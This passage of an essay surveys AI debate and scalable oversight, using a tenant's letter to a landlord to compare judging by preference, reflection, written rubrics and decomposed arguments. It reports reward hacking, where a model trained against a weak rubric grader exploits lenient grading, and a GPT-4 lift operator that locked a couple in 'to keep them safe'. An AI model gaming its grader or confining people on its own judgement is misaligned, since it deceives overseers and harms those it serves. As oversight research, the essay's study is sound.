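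| Point | Weight on its own | Firm side starts | Friendly side starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord ignored a polite message last month | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| The lease comes up for renewal in spring | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| The law entitles the tenant to a prompt repair | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| The landlord once fixed the boiler on a Sunday | −3 | −2 | −4 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **+2** | **−4** |

Without the distortion, the friendly draft wins narrowly. With it, the result depends on who starts, even though the judge hears the same four points either way and neither debater lies or leaves anything out. If the firm side starts, the unanswered message puts the firm draft ahead, and the judge then plays down the renewal and the Sunday repair and picks the firm draft. If the friendly side starts, the judge picks the friendly draft by a wide margin.

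More argument would not necessarily fix this. An argument settles the matter for a draft if nothing added later can make the judge abandon that draft. If her verdict depends only on which arguments she has heard, at most one draft can have such an argument. If the firm draft and the friendly draft each had one, she would have to stay with both drafts after hearing both arguments, which is impossible. But if her verdict also depends on the order of the arguments, reflection could end at either draft. She may stay permanently with the firm draft if she hears argument S and then T, and with the friendly one if she hears T first.

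The best reply is that the judge in the table hasn't finished reflecting. Her habit of favouring the leader is a bias that people seldom notice unaided, so an opponent who pointed it out would be doing something useful. The format of the debate can help too. In *Leader-Driven Primacy*, Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) used the order of product information to influence choices between two equally attractive brands, and found that the effect shrank when they encouraged people to think about one brand at a time. A judge could review the whole case about the firm draft, then the whole case about the friendly one, before comparing them.

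*The Synthesis of Preference* reports Itamar Simonson's argument that researchers have overstated how far people construct their preferences, often by using methods that make such effects as likely as possible, and that people have many inherent preferences. A tenant's wish for a warm flat may well be inherent, but that is harder to believe of a rater's preference between two competent letters to a man she has never heard of.

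How long these effects last also matters. Simon and colleagues (2008) describe how people change the weight they give to considerations until one option is clearly ahead, and ask whether the change persists after the decision. If the change fades, a developer could show the judge the same transcript a week later and see whether she changes her mind. If it persists, the debate has altered her preferences, and asking her again would only confirm the result.

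A developer may not need reflection to have a single end point. crazy88 and a co-author make a similar point in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. One of Sobel's early objections to ideal advisers was that a person has many possible informed selves, at different times, who may give conflicting advice. The co-authors reply that this is a bigger problem for a theory that defines a person's good than for a method that tries to discover it, because a method can be useful without being exact. They suggest a parliament of simulated versions of the person, developed along different paths, who vote and trade with one another.

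A simple version of this would be to swap the speaking order, as with the holiday plans, and use several judges. If the verdicts split, the developer has learned that this comparison has no stable answer, which a single debate would not have shown. Taking the majority verdict anyway would be less reassuring, because a majority of one person's possible selves can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, just as a majority of raters can.

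Large decisions raise a more basic problem than order. Norlin's (1995) review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* explains Connie Rosati's contrast between choosing ice cream and choosing a whole life. Trying liquorice ice cream doesn't change the tastes you judge it with. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of indifference is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no settled character from which to prefer either. A user's question about whether to leave law for nursing is closer to this choice between lives, while a letter about a boiler is much closer to the ice cream.

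### Whose reflection is it?

Irving and Askell write mainly about aligning an AI system with one person's values, because that is already difficult. When the judge is a hired rater, a perfect debate would reveal what the rater would choose on reflection, but the tenant might choose differently after equally good reflection.

Critics of ideal-adviser theories doubt that a person's informed self can speak even for that person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. The informed self's wish to spend the evening on a hard problem has little to do with what would be good for the labourer. Peter Railton tries to avoid this problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual person to want. Shemmer objects that the informed self still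 needs a standard for adjusting its own preferences to suit someone less informed. An adviser who has learned to love fine wine might not recommend it because the actual person wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. But that reasoning relies on an idea of what is good for the person, which the theory was supposed to provide.

Norlin reports a related objection from Rosati, that people may not care what their ideal adviser wants. The adviser needs empathy to understand how a blunt remark hurts a friend, but someone without empathy may be unmoved by the adviser's conclusion. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would. A tenant who enjoys a fight might likewise be unmoved by a rater's considered preference for a gentle letter.

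Sobel thinks critics make too much of this distance. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to a preference the child doesn't have yet, but that would still be the child's own. People also ask locals where to eat without feeling that the advice comes from an alien point of view. This works because the locals are likely to share the visitor's tastes in the relevant ways, so the example is a stronger argument for using raters who resemble the user than for using whoever is available.

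Norlin offers a more modest standard, which suits an assistant better. The adviser could know only what the actual person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know about the options. The better draft of the letter might then be the one the tenant would choose after a ten-minute explanation of repair law and the lease. This is a much more ordinary target than reflective equilibrium, and a developer could test it by giving real tenants the explanation and asking which draft they would choose.

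Shemmer adds the condition that someone could in principle justify your informed self's advice to you, or to a person you have good reason to trust. Suppose your informed self goes through a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require, and now wants you to convert too. Shemmer argues that this isn't acceptable advice unless it meets the condition. Debate is well suited to this condition because it produces reasons in ordinary language. If the firm draft wins because the landlord has ignored two messages, the assistant can tell the tenant so. But if it wins because of something that moved only the rater, the assistant would struggle to explain its choice, and the developer should be suspicious of the verdict.

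A developer could also change the rater's question from "Which draft do you prefer?" to "Which draft would this tenant prefer after thinking it over?" Reflection would then correct the rater's beliefs about the tenant as well as her own biases. But somebody would still have to decide which of the tenant's wishes are mistakes. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* identifies this as a general difficulty for theories that base well-being on people's attitudes, because they have to separate flawed attitudes from sound ones while leaving final authority with the person. If the tenant wants to send a furious message, an assistant can mention the lease renewal, but it can't assume that what the tenant would want when calmer is what the tenant really wants.

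### Tastes that argument leaves alone

Reflection changes preferences that rest on a mistake, but some preferences don't rest on one. Kirwin observes that if one person likes vanilla ice cream and another likes peanut-butter-cup, it would be strange to insist that one of them is mistaken. Sobel notes that in matters of mere taste people are usually well informed about the options. Someone who has eaten both flavours has little to learn about how they taste, so there is little for an argument to correct.

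Debate often can't change a rater's taste in prose. A rater who has read both drafts already knows how "I trust this finds you well" sounds to her. If she dislikes the phrase partly because of how she expects the landlord to react, evidence can correct that expectation. But if she would dislike it even in a letter that worked, no amount of debate will change her mind. Her dislike is then one of her values by Irving and Askell's definition, and an assistant trained on her reflective verdicts will learn to avoid the phrase even for tenants who would happily use it.

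The best reply is to ask the rater to reflect on the fact that she is choosing a letter for someone else to sign. Most people would agree that their own dislike of a greeting shouldn't decide that choice, just as they agree that an applicant's name shouldn't decide who gets an interview. She can set her dislike aside here and still follow it in her own letters. Only experiments can show whether raters do this when a debater reminds them. If the two drafts differ only in the greeting, a rater who sets her dislike aside will have no reason to prefer either.

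## Third view: the judge should apply values stated in advance

A judge who sets aside her dislike of a draft's greeting still needs a standard to judge by. On the third view, someone should write that standard down before the debate begins. The debaters then argue about whether each draft meets it, and the judge rules on that question rather than on which draft she prefers.

When the standard is stated in advance, debaters can check each other's claims about whether a draft meets it. If the standard requires a date for the repair and a debater falsely claims that the friendly draft sets one, the opponent can quote the draft to show that it doesn't. Two raters with opposite feelings about landlords should then reach the same verdict. But whoever writes the standard still has to decide what makes a letter good.

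### Turning written lines into a reward

Developers already train models on written standards, usually without a debate. The standard is often a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the calculation. A second model, the grader, reads a response and sets g = 1 for each criterion that holds and g = 0 for each that doesn't. Desirable features have a positive weight w, and undesirable ones a negative weight. The reward is:

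R = [Σ w·g (positive weights) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (negative weights)] / Σ |w| (all weights)

R ranges from 0 to 1, and a response scores higher by having the desirable features and avoiding the undesirable ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that training on an answer key is a special case in which the rubric's only criterion is matching the correct answer. Developers can therefore use the same method to train models to solve maths problems and to write letters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining rubric and answer-key rewards did better than using either alone.

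A fixed rubric also gives every option a single total, which prevents the circular rankings described under the first view. Language models acting as judges need a fixed rubric because they tend to change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that writing one rubric per question and using it for every pair substantially reduced the problem. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues more broadly that a reward should come from explicit reasoning under principles that people can inspect and edit. Its system beat the strongest ordinary open reward model by an average of 5.1 points across four benchmarks.

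In a debate, the judge would do the grader's job, and the debaters would argue about the value of each g.

### Standards from the user

The tenant is the obvious person to write the standard for judging a tenant's letter. "Keep it polite, but I need heating by Friday" already gives the judge two criteria. Most users write less than this, so researchers have tried to infer the rest from what users said before.

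Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested how accurately reward models judge answers without a stated standard. They used 2,830 questions from different users about art, lifestyle and society, each with a list of that user's criteria for a good answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that avoided meeting them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy, but on the user's criteria the first kind averaged over 4.8 out of 5 and the second under 1.5. Reward models were then asked to pick the answer that suited the user, without access to the criteria or the user's history. The best model chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, compared with 50% for guessing. Ma and colleagues think it did better than chance partly because what one user wants overlaps with what most people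 want.

A model that did have the list agreed with the human ratings on which answer was better in 97.5% of pairs. The test was easy because Gemini had written the answers to meet or miss those criteria, and two competent letters would differ less. Still, the gap suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding out what the user wants, and less is in checking an answer against a list.

When Ma and colleagues gave reward models up to ten of the user's earlier questions unchanged, accuracy fell. When they trained another model to turn those questions into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. In a debate, a list is also useful because the debaters can dispute it. If a tenant's list includes "wants to stay on good terms with the landlord", an opponent can point out that the tenant has never said so. Without that challenge, a judge would apply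 the criterion even if it were wrong.

### Standards from the developer

A developer can write criteria for millions of users who have stated none. Mahmoud and colleagues studied the effect of training a model heavily on such criteria. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then checked the results with three frontier models that were not used in training.

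With the weak grader, the reward rose while the checkers' scores levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the grader newly credited at each stage. On medical questions, the share of these that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end. The grader's most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to accept a response that did only one of two things a criterion required. With the stronger grader, the share rejected by all three checkers stayed between 15% and 21%.

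Debate might help with this kind of mistake. If the rubric asks for a date and a phone number and the letter gives only the date, a critic can point that out and the judge can check it in seconds.

The second finding is harder for debate to fix. Even with the stronger grader, judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who compared the responses without it preferred the original one. Training had made the responses more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the rubric didn't penalise those faults enough. A critic in a debate could complain that a response is bloated, but a judge who follows the rubric strictly has to ignore the complaint if no line mentions length. If the judge may add a line, she needs a standard beyond the written rubric to decide which additions are fair.

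Developers can also draw the criteria from reasons that people have given. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 12,000 comparisons in which people had explained their verdicts to train a model to list the points a good explanation should cover. They then applied it to another 48,000 comparisons that recorded only a verdict. If an AI judge's explanation covers m points correctly, omits u and gets e wrong, it scores 2m / (2m + u + 2e), so an error lowers the score more than an omission does. An explanation with three correct points, one omission and one error scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge gets this score only if its verdict is also right. Judges trained this way did better on all seven benchmarks they tried. However, the reasons come from people who compared responses for a dataset, and those people may not share the tenant's priorities.

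### Standards from a panel

A panel can write the standard or apply its own values directly. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the public helped write the standard. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 US adults proposed over 1,100 statements about how an AI should behave and cast over 38,000 votes on them. The project kept statements that reached a threshold of agreement within each group of like-minded participants. He and colleagues doubt that many of the results would work as rules. For example, "Choose the response that is most worthwhile" gives a judge almost nothing to apply.

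*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) takes the second approach. Its system learns a separate reward model for each participant. Some of these models form a jury, each ranks the candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. Anyone can inspect the votes. An ordinary reward model also combines people's preferences, but the process is hidden, so a majority's taste can become the score without anyone having chosen that.

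The choice of jurors and voting rule can still decide the result. Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by assigning different weights to values such as equality and authority. On a question about gender equality, a jury of 30 from each century picked a different response. A jury drawn from all three centuries usually chose the 16th-century favourite under two voting rules and the 20th-century favourite under the other two. The mixed jury's usual choice was the same under all four rules for only one of the three questions. Freedman set the values by hand, so the results illustrate how voting works but don't measure real people.

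She prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. Under this method, adding a slightly reworded copy of an option can't change the result, whereas adding the copy of the Crete plan did change it under an ordinary reward model's Borda scores. This matters for an assistant because language models tend to produce clusters of similar drafts.

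Panels of language models reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but they don't necessarily represent the people who will live with their verdicts. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) scored debates with six judges drawn from three models, after a trial on six sample debates suggested that a panel was more reliable than one judge. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) takes the median of five models' ratings of harm in medical answers, which stops the model that rates everything as harmful from dominating.

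### CHAL: one question under three standards

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), Giovannelli and Kent describe their debate system, CHAL (Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language), in which the judge's values are settings that a researcher can change. They argue that debate is most valuable on questions with no correct answer, where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position.

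Each debater in CHAL keeps a structured record of its beliefs, in which definitions, assumptions and evidence support claims, and every item has a strength between 0 and 1. In each round, the debaters challenge items in each other's records and reply to the challenges. A separate model, the adjudicator, gives the challenger and the defender a score for logic and a score for ethics. It combines them with weights that add up to 1:

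total = w_L × logic score + w_E × ethics score

If one side leads by at least 0.15, it wins the exchange. Otherwise the exchange is unresolved. The debaters then revise their beliefs in response to the verdicts, and the next round begins.

In the main experiment, an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" debated whether free will exists. OpenAI's o4-mini played both debaters and the adjudicator. Giovannelli and Kent ran ten five-round debates under each of three settings, all starting from the same beliefs. For logic, the adjudicator combined formal validity, a list of informal fallacies and Bayesian reasoning about evidence. For ethics, it used Kant's duty-based theory.

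| | Pure logic | Balanced | Pure ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (logic, ethics) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Empiricist's mean score | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Supernaturalist's mean score | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0.18 |
| Debates the Empiricist won | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Debates the Supernaturalist won | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Exchanges left unresolved | 7.8% | 11.8% | 73.2% |

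Each score is a debater's average result over all its exchanges, on a scale from −1 to 1. The wins under pure ethics add up to 11, presumably because one tied debate counted as a win for both sides.

In one exchange from a balanced debate, where logic and ethics had equal weight, the Empiricist cited a study in which brain recordings predicted people's decisions. The Supernaturalist asked how anyone could tell that measurement error explained the rest. The adjudicator gave the Empiricist's reply 0.8 for logic but only 0.3 for ethics, on the grounds that denying free will undermines human autonomy. It gave the Supernaturalist's challenge 0.6 for logic and 0.5 for ethics. Both totals came to 0.55, so the exchange was unresolved. The Empiricist would have won on logic alone and lost on ethics alone.

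Several things limit what the reversal in the table can support. The debaters made similar but not identical arguments in each setting. Under pure logic, the Supernaturalist lost its claims about the soul early and was arguing from neuroscience by the final round. Under pure ethics, nearly three quarters of exchanges had no winner because most of the disputes were about evidence and had no ethical side, so the Supernaturalist's wins came from a minority of exchanges. Kant's ethics treats free choice as the basis of morality, so the standard favoured one side before the debate began. Some of the studies that debaters cited, such as "Doe & Roe", look invented. The adjudicator's procedure doesn't include checking whether a study exists, so a high score for logic doesn't mean that the premises were true.

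Giovannelli and Kent caution that setting a weight to zero removes its direct influence on the verdict, but not the values the model already has. Models absorb values from their training text and from later training on human feedback, and instructions can steer these values only so far. An adjudicator on the "pure logic" setting may still favor some conclusions over others. With CHAL, Giovannelli and Kent aim for a standard that researchers can see and vary, which they think is achievable, rather than a judge without values.

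The experiment also used ethics to decide what most people would consider a factual question. In the landlord case, this would be like judging whether a draft cites the right statute by how kind the draft is. A written standard should therefore specify which disputes it governs and leave factual questions to evidence.

### Who chooses, and who interprets

CHAL supports the main argument for stating values, which is that verdicts depend on them anyway. A developer can change a written standard and run the debate again, which nobody can do with an ordinary rater's values. A user who dislikes the result can also object to a particular line or weight in the standard.

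Critics reply that stating values in advance only helps people who have some say over the standard. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, discuss words with several legitimate meanings, such as "qualified" in a search for job candidates. When a model settles on one meaning, the power to define the word moves to the people who design and deploy the model, who don't have to justify their reading as a court would. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. Debate helps here because each debater can defend a different meaning of "considerate" in front of the judge. But the user normally sees only the draft the assistant learned to write, and never learns that the word was in dispute.

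Written values also conflict with one another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one of them, a user presenting to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. A judge would reward the promise under a rubric made from the user's wishes but penalise it under a developer's rule about honesty.

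In one study, three models checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published standards. On requests where the five behaved most differently, all five broke the standards 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they behaved most alike. Some of these failures came from principles that contradict each other. In other cases, very different answers all passed, so the standards gave no guidance about which was best. The requests were designed to cause conflict, so these figures don't show how often principles would conflict over an ordinary letter. But as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes, whenever principles conflict or leave a gap, annotators and the training process determine the choice, which brings back the unstated preferences that the written standard was meant to replace.

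Legal systems handle conflicts between rules by ranking them, and He and colleagues point out that AI training mostly lacks such safeguards. A ranking would suit the three sources. The developer's lines about honesty could come first, the user's stated wishes second, and a panel's defaults could cover whatever the user hasn't mentioned. The cloud paragraph would then be short and confident, as the user asked, but wouldn't guarantee the saving.

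Ranking the values doesn't remove the need to interpret each one. He and colleagues asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When told of a virus outside, it locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. The three checkers in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues had the full text of OpenAI's standards, yet any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time, often because they interpreted the principles differently. In two debates under the same Kantian standard, CHAL's adjudicator gave opposite verdicts on the claim that moral responsibility implies free will. The claim's defender won one exchange by 0.8 to 0.3 and lost the other by the same margin. The adjudicator stressed respect for persons in the first and the need for workable moral rules in the second, and both are recognisably Kantian concerns.

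He and colleagues tried two remedies on 5,000 real conversations with chatbots. They rewrote ambiguous rules until a panel of models disagreed less about them, and they told the models which method of interpretation to use. Both made the models' judgements more consistent. This helps with training, since inconsistent judgements make the reward noisy, but a panel can still agree on a reading that the user would reject.

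### A three-line rubric for the landlord letter

Suppose the tenant and the developer settle on three lines for the message about the heating. The firm draft cites the law correctly, and the friendly draft doesn't mention it.

| Line | Weight | Firm draft | Friendly draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a date for the repair | 3 | Yes | No |
| Misstates the law | −3 | No | No |
| Is considerate to the landlord | 2 | Arguable | Yes |
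| **Reward** | | **0.75 or 1.00** | **0.625** |

The first line settles a dispute that a judge might otherwise decide by intuition. The debater for the friendly draft may argue that asking for a date is as good as setting one, but the opponent can quote the line and the draft. The second line works the same way, with the statute as evidence. If the firm draft did misstate the law, its score would fall to 0.375, or to 0.625, a tie, if the judge found it considerate.

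The third line is different because quoting the drafts can't settle what "considerate" means. One debater can say that a clear deadline is considerate because the landlord knows where he stands, and the other can say that quoting the law in a first message treats him as an opponent. The developer could replace the word with something easier to check, such as "contains no threat", but then the judge has to decide whether a reference to the law is a threat.

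With these weights, the firm draft wins whether or not the judge finds it considerate. If the third line's weight is 4 instead of 2, the friendly draft scores 0.70, and the firm draft scores 1.00 if the judge finds it considerate and 0.60 if not, so the winner depends on that judgment. Choosing between 2 and 4 brings back the original question of whether this tenant cares more about a quick repair or good relations. The rubric leaves that question open but expresses it as a number that the tenant can see and change. An assistant could set the number by asking the tenant one question, which would improve on a rater's guess.

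The rubric doesn't cover the forecast about the lease. A debater who believes the firm draft will make the tenant lose their home can't appeal to any criterion in it. Adding "doesn't put the lease at risk" would allow that argument, but the judge would then have the difficult task of assessing a prediction that nobody can check.

The rubric also cannot distinguish between drafts that meet all its criteria. A polite message that asks for a visit by Friday and mentions the law at the end scores 1.00. The same message with two extra paragraphs on the history of the boiler also scores 1.00, although almost any tenant would rather send the shorter one.

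## Fourth view: judgements about help do not break into pieces that debate can settle

The three-line rubric for the landlord letter scored each line separately and added up the scores. That works only if the value of one part of a letter doesn't depend on the other parts. Sceptics doubt that it works for many judgements that matter. The same doubt applies to debate, which also relies on breaking a large judgement into small ones. If a verdict on a letter can't be divided this way, the judge could rule correctly on every small dispute and still choose the wrong letter.

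*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) gives the most developed version of this case. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, is among its four authors. The paper asks whether AI agents could safely take over the research needed to show that their more powerful successors are safe. It divides tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. Experts agree on what counts as success in a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. A fuzzy task has no clear test of success, but people may still judge it reliably. For example, people rarely make mistakes about whether a photograph shows a bus, though nobody can say exactly what makes it a picture of one. The paper's concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

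It counts writing among the fuzzy tasks that people judge well, so its argument doesn't automatically apply to a letter. A tenant can usually tell whether a draft sounds polite, but will find it much harder to tell whether the draft will get the heating fixed without souring relations with the landlord. The sceptics' case is relevant to that harder judgement.

### Small questions that still need judgement

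Most methods of scalable oversight assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. Sceptics give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. This is only one piece of a safety assessment, but experts could easily disagree about it, and a wrong answer would undermine every conclusion that relied on the experiment.

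The question of which letter is better also splits into smaller ones, such as whether the tone is right, whether Friday is a reasonable deadline, and whether it is wise to mention the law. These are narrower, but none can be checked the way the wording of a statute can. The debaters could split the question about Friday again, and some of the resulting questions would be factual, such as how soon a heating engineer could come. Another would be how long someone should have to put up with a cold flat, and further splitting won't turn that into a question of fact.

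The sceptics accept that splitting a question still helps if people judge the smaller questions more accurately than the whole. That seems likely for the deadline, since a judge who thinks about Friday on its own may remember that engineers are busy in January. It seems less likely for tone, since a judge who sees only the sentence "I understand that you are responsible for the boiler" can't tell whether it is a courteous reminder or the start of a quarrel.

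### How tone, deadline and law affect one another

Suppose a judge reads four polite versions of the letter and gives each a mark out of ten.

| | Doesn't mention the law | Mentions the law in the last line |
|---|---|---|
| Sets no date | 4 | 3 |
| Asks for a visit by Friday | 6 | 8 |

If the letter gives no date, mentioning the law lowers its score by one point, because it sounds like a threat with no request attached. If the letter gives a date, mentioning the law raises the score by two points, because it explains why the tenant can reasonably ask for a visit by Friday. Tone would complicate this further, since the same last line in a curt letter might annoy the landlord with or without a date.

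Now suppose two debates each settle the value of adding one feature to the plain letter. They correctly conclude that the date is worth +2 and the law −1. Adding these to the plain letter's score of 4 gives 6 for the letter with only the date and 5 for the letter with both features, so the letter with only the date appears to win. But the judge actually prefers the letter with both.

The debaters could ask about combinations of features instead, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If a letter can either have or lack each feature, three features give 8 combinations and twenty give 1,048,576. With that many, it is easier to ask the judge which whole letter she prefers.

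That is what happens in the holiday debate, where the judge reads the whole exchange and then chooses, without adding up separate rulings on passports and weather. The sceptics' objection is therefore strongest against the more formal versions of debate, in which a ruling on one small claim decides the result. An informal debate avoids this by letting the judge combine the pieces in her head, but the result then depends on how well she does it, and debate was supposed to make such difficult judgements unnecessary.

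Irving and colleagues worried in the founding paper that many judgements require weighing several lines of evidence, while a debate explores only one. A single fact about a passport can rule out a trip to Bali, but a choice between two letters usually rests on several modest reasons. They suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, so that the debate narrows to one consideration.

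This works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She also has to say how many are below 50 and how many are between 50 and 100. The true numbers are 15 and 10, so at least one of her numbers must be wrong if they add up to 26. Bob points to a half with a wrong number, Alice splits it again, and they continue until the judge has to check a single number. A false total always contains a false part in this case, whereas in the example of the four letters the judge reached a false total from parts that were all true.

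Another of their rules lets a debater refute only one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent has made several. This works for a proof, where one false step invalidates the argument. But if the friendly draft has five modest points in its favour, refuting one leaves four, and those may be enough to make it the better draft. Even if the debaters state their confidence in each point, the judge still doesn't know how much five modest points are worth together.

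AI judges also struggle to keep their rulings on parts consistent with their rulings on the whole. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked models whether responses broke the rules in OpenAI's published standards. In one case, a response told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it checked all 57 rules together. Every model they tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, and the models were almost always more lenient on a rule when they saw it as part of a larger set.

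This result only partly supports the sceptics. A response that breaks one rule fails the whole set, so at least one of the two rulings on melatonin must be wrong, and checking rules one at a time may be the more careful method. No such logic applies to a letter, so we can't use it to tell whether the judge was wrong about the parts or the whole. Liao and colleagues made judges more consistent by training them further and by writing clearer rules, but prompting them to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help.

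### Evidence that overlaps

The sceptics' other objection is about combining uncertain evidence. Suppose ten research papers each suggest that a new AI model is safe. Together they look convincing, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, a flaw in that theory would undermine them all. Even if each paper stated its own uncertainty correctly, the overall assessment could be far too confident. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence.

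The same thing can happen with evidence about one landlord. The debater for the friendly draft might offer three signs that he responds well to kindness: he once fixed the boiler on a Sunday, a neighbour calls him decent, and the letting agent says he is quick with repairs. Suppose each sign is three times as likely if he does respond well to kindness as if he doesn't. If the judge starts with even odds and the signs are independent, the odds rise to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. But if the neighbour and the agent are both repeating the story about that Sunday, the three signs count as one, and the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

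Forecasts are also hard to combine. Suppose the debaters agree that a firm letter carries a 20% risk of a delayed repair, a 20% risk that the landlord won't renew the lease and a 20% risk of a dispute over the deposit. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 49%. If all three depend on whether the landlord takes offence, so that they happen together or not at all, the chance is 20%. Debaters who agree on each separate risk can therefore still disagree about how risky the letter is.

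An opponent can sometimes expose the overlap with a factual claim that the judge may be able to check, such as "The neighbour only knows about the Sunday repair". The sceptics accept that some connections are easy to find, but they point out that pieces of evidence can be linked as a group even when no two of them are. Ten pieces form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Asking an AI to pick the few most important pieces would reduce the work, but the judge would then have to trust its selection.

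The debaters may also share a mistake. If both are copies of one model that has learned a wrong idea of how landlords react to legal language, neither is likely to challenge that idea. The causes of correlated errors that the sceptics list include shared training and biases common to human reviewers.

Overlapping evidence is probably a smaller problem for a letter than for a safety assessment that draws on hundreds of experiments. A tenant may know only five relevant facts about the landlord, and a good opponent would probably notice most of the connections between them. Interactions between the parts of a letter are harder to deal with, because they arise even when everyone has all the facts.

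### How far the doubts go

Irving has serious doubts about current methods but believes theory can improve them. In comments on an online forum, he describes debate as a way to speed up a much larger calculation, in which people would examine every branch of the argument. He asks whether this larger calculation would give an acceptable result despite small errors, and whether training with debate would give the same result. If people are systematically biased, the larger calculation can go wrong before debate has any effect. For example, a judge who believes that landlords respond only to threats would choose badly even after examining every branch. Irving hopes, however, that some protocols can tolerate certain kinds of systematic error.

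In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving says that nobody has a good solution to obfuscated arguments, in which mistakes are hidden. Beth Barnes discovered the problem in experiments at OpenAI, where people debated physics questions in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several other weaknesses in the rules, but not this one. Irving adds that current models become much less accurate after a few turns of arguing back and forth. That matters for any method that breaks a claim into smaller parts over several rounds.

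Others are more pessimistic about the whole enterprise. In August 2026, Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said near the start that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not solve "superalignment", the problem of aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement. Their dispute is about superhuman systems, and someone on either side could still think that debate could help people choose between letters.

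### Claims that can survive a few mistakes

Theorists reply to the sceptics by accepting only arguments that don't depend on every piece being exactly right. In prover-estimator debate, Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, and Alice has to pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Alice can win with an honest argument if it is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. If neither debater can find a flaw in Bob's estimates, Bob wins, so Alice gains nothing from an argument too complicated for anyone to check.

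When stability fails, an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments, but Alice may lose even with a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Alice needs only one stable argument for her case, however many unstable ones exist. A 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

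In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that covers the same class of problems. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule for combining these answers, and under that rule they have to support her overall answer.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the smaller claims. If the sensitivity is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses immediately.
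3. Otherwise, Bob picks one smaller claim at random, favouring those on which the conclusion depends most. Alice splits that claim in turn, and the process repeats.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules on the single claim that remains. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her about it.

Their example is a claim in social science that everyone will accept if a majority of published papers correctly support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers correctly support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that he picks one she is wrong about is at least 17/66, or about 1/4. The sensitivity is the inverse of that chance, about 4.

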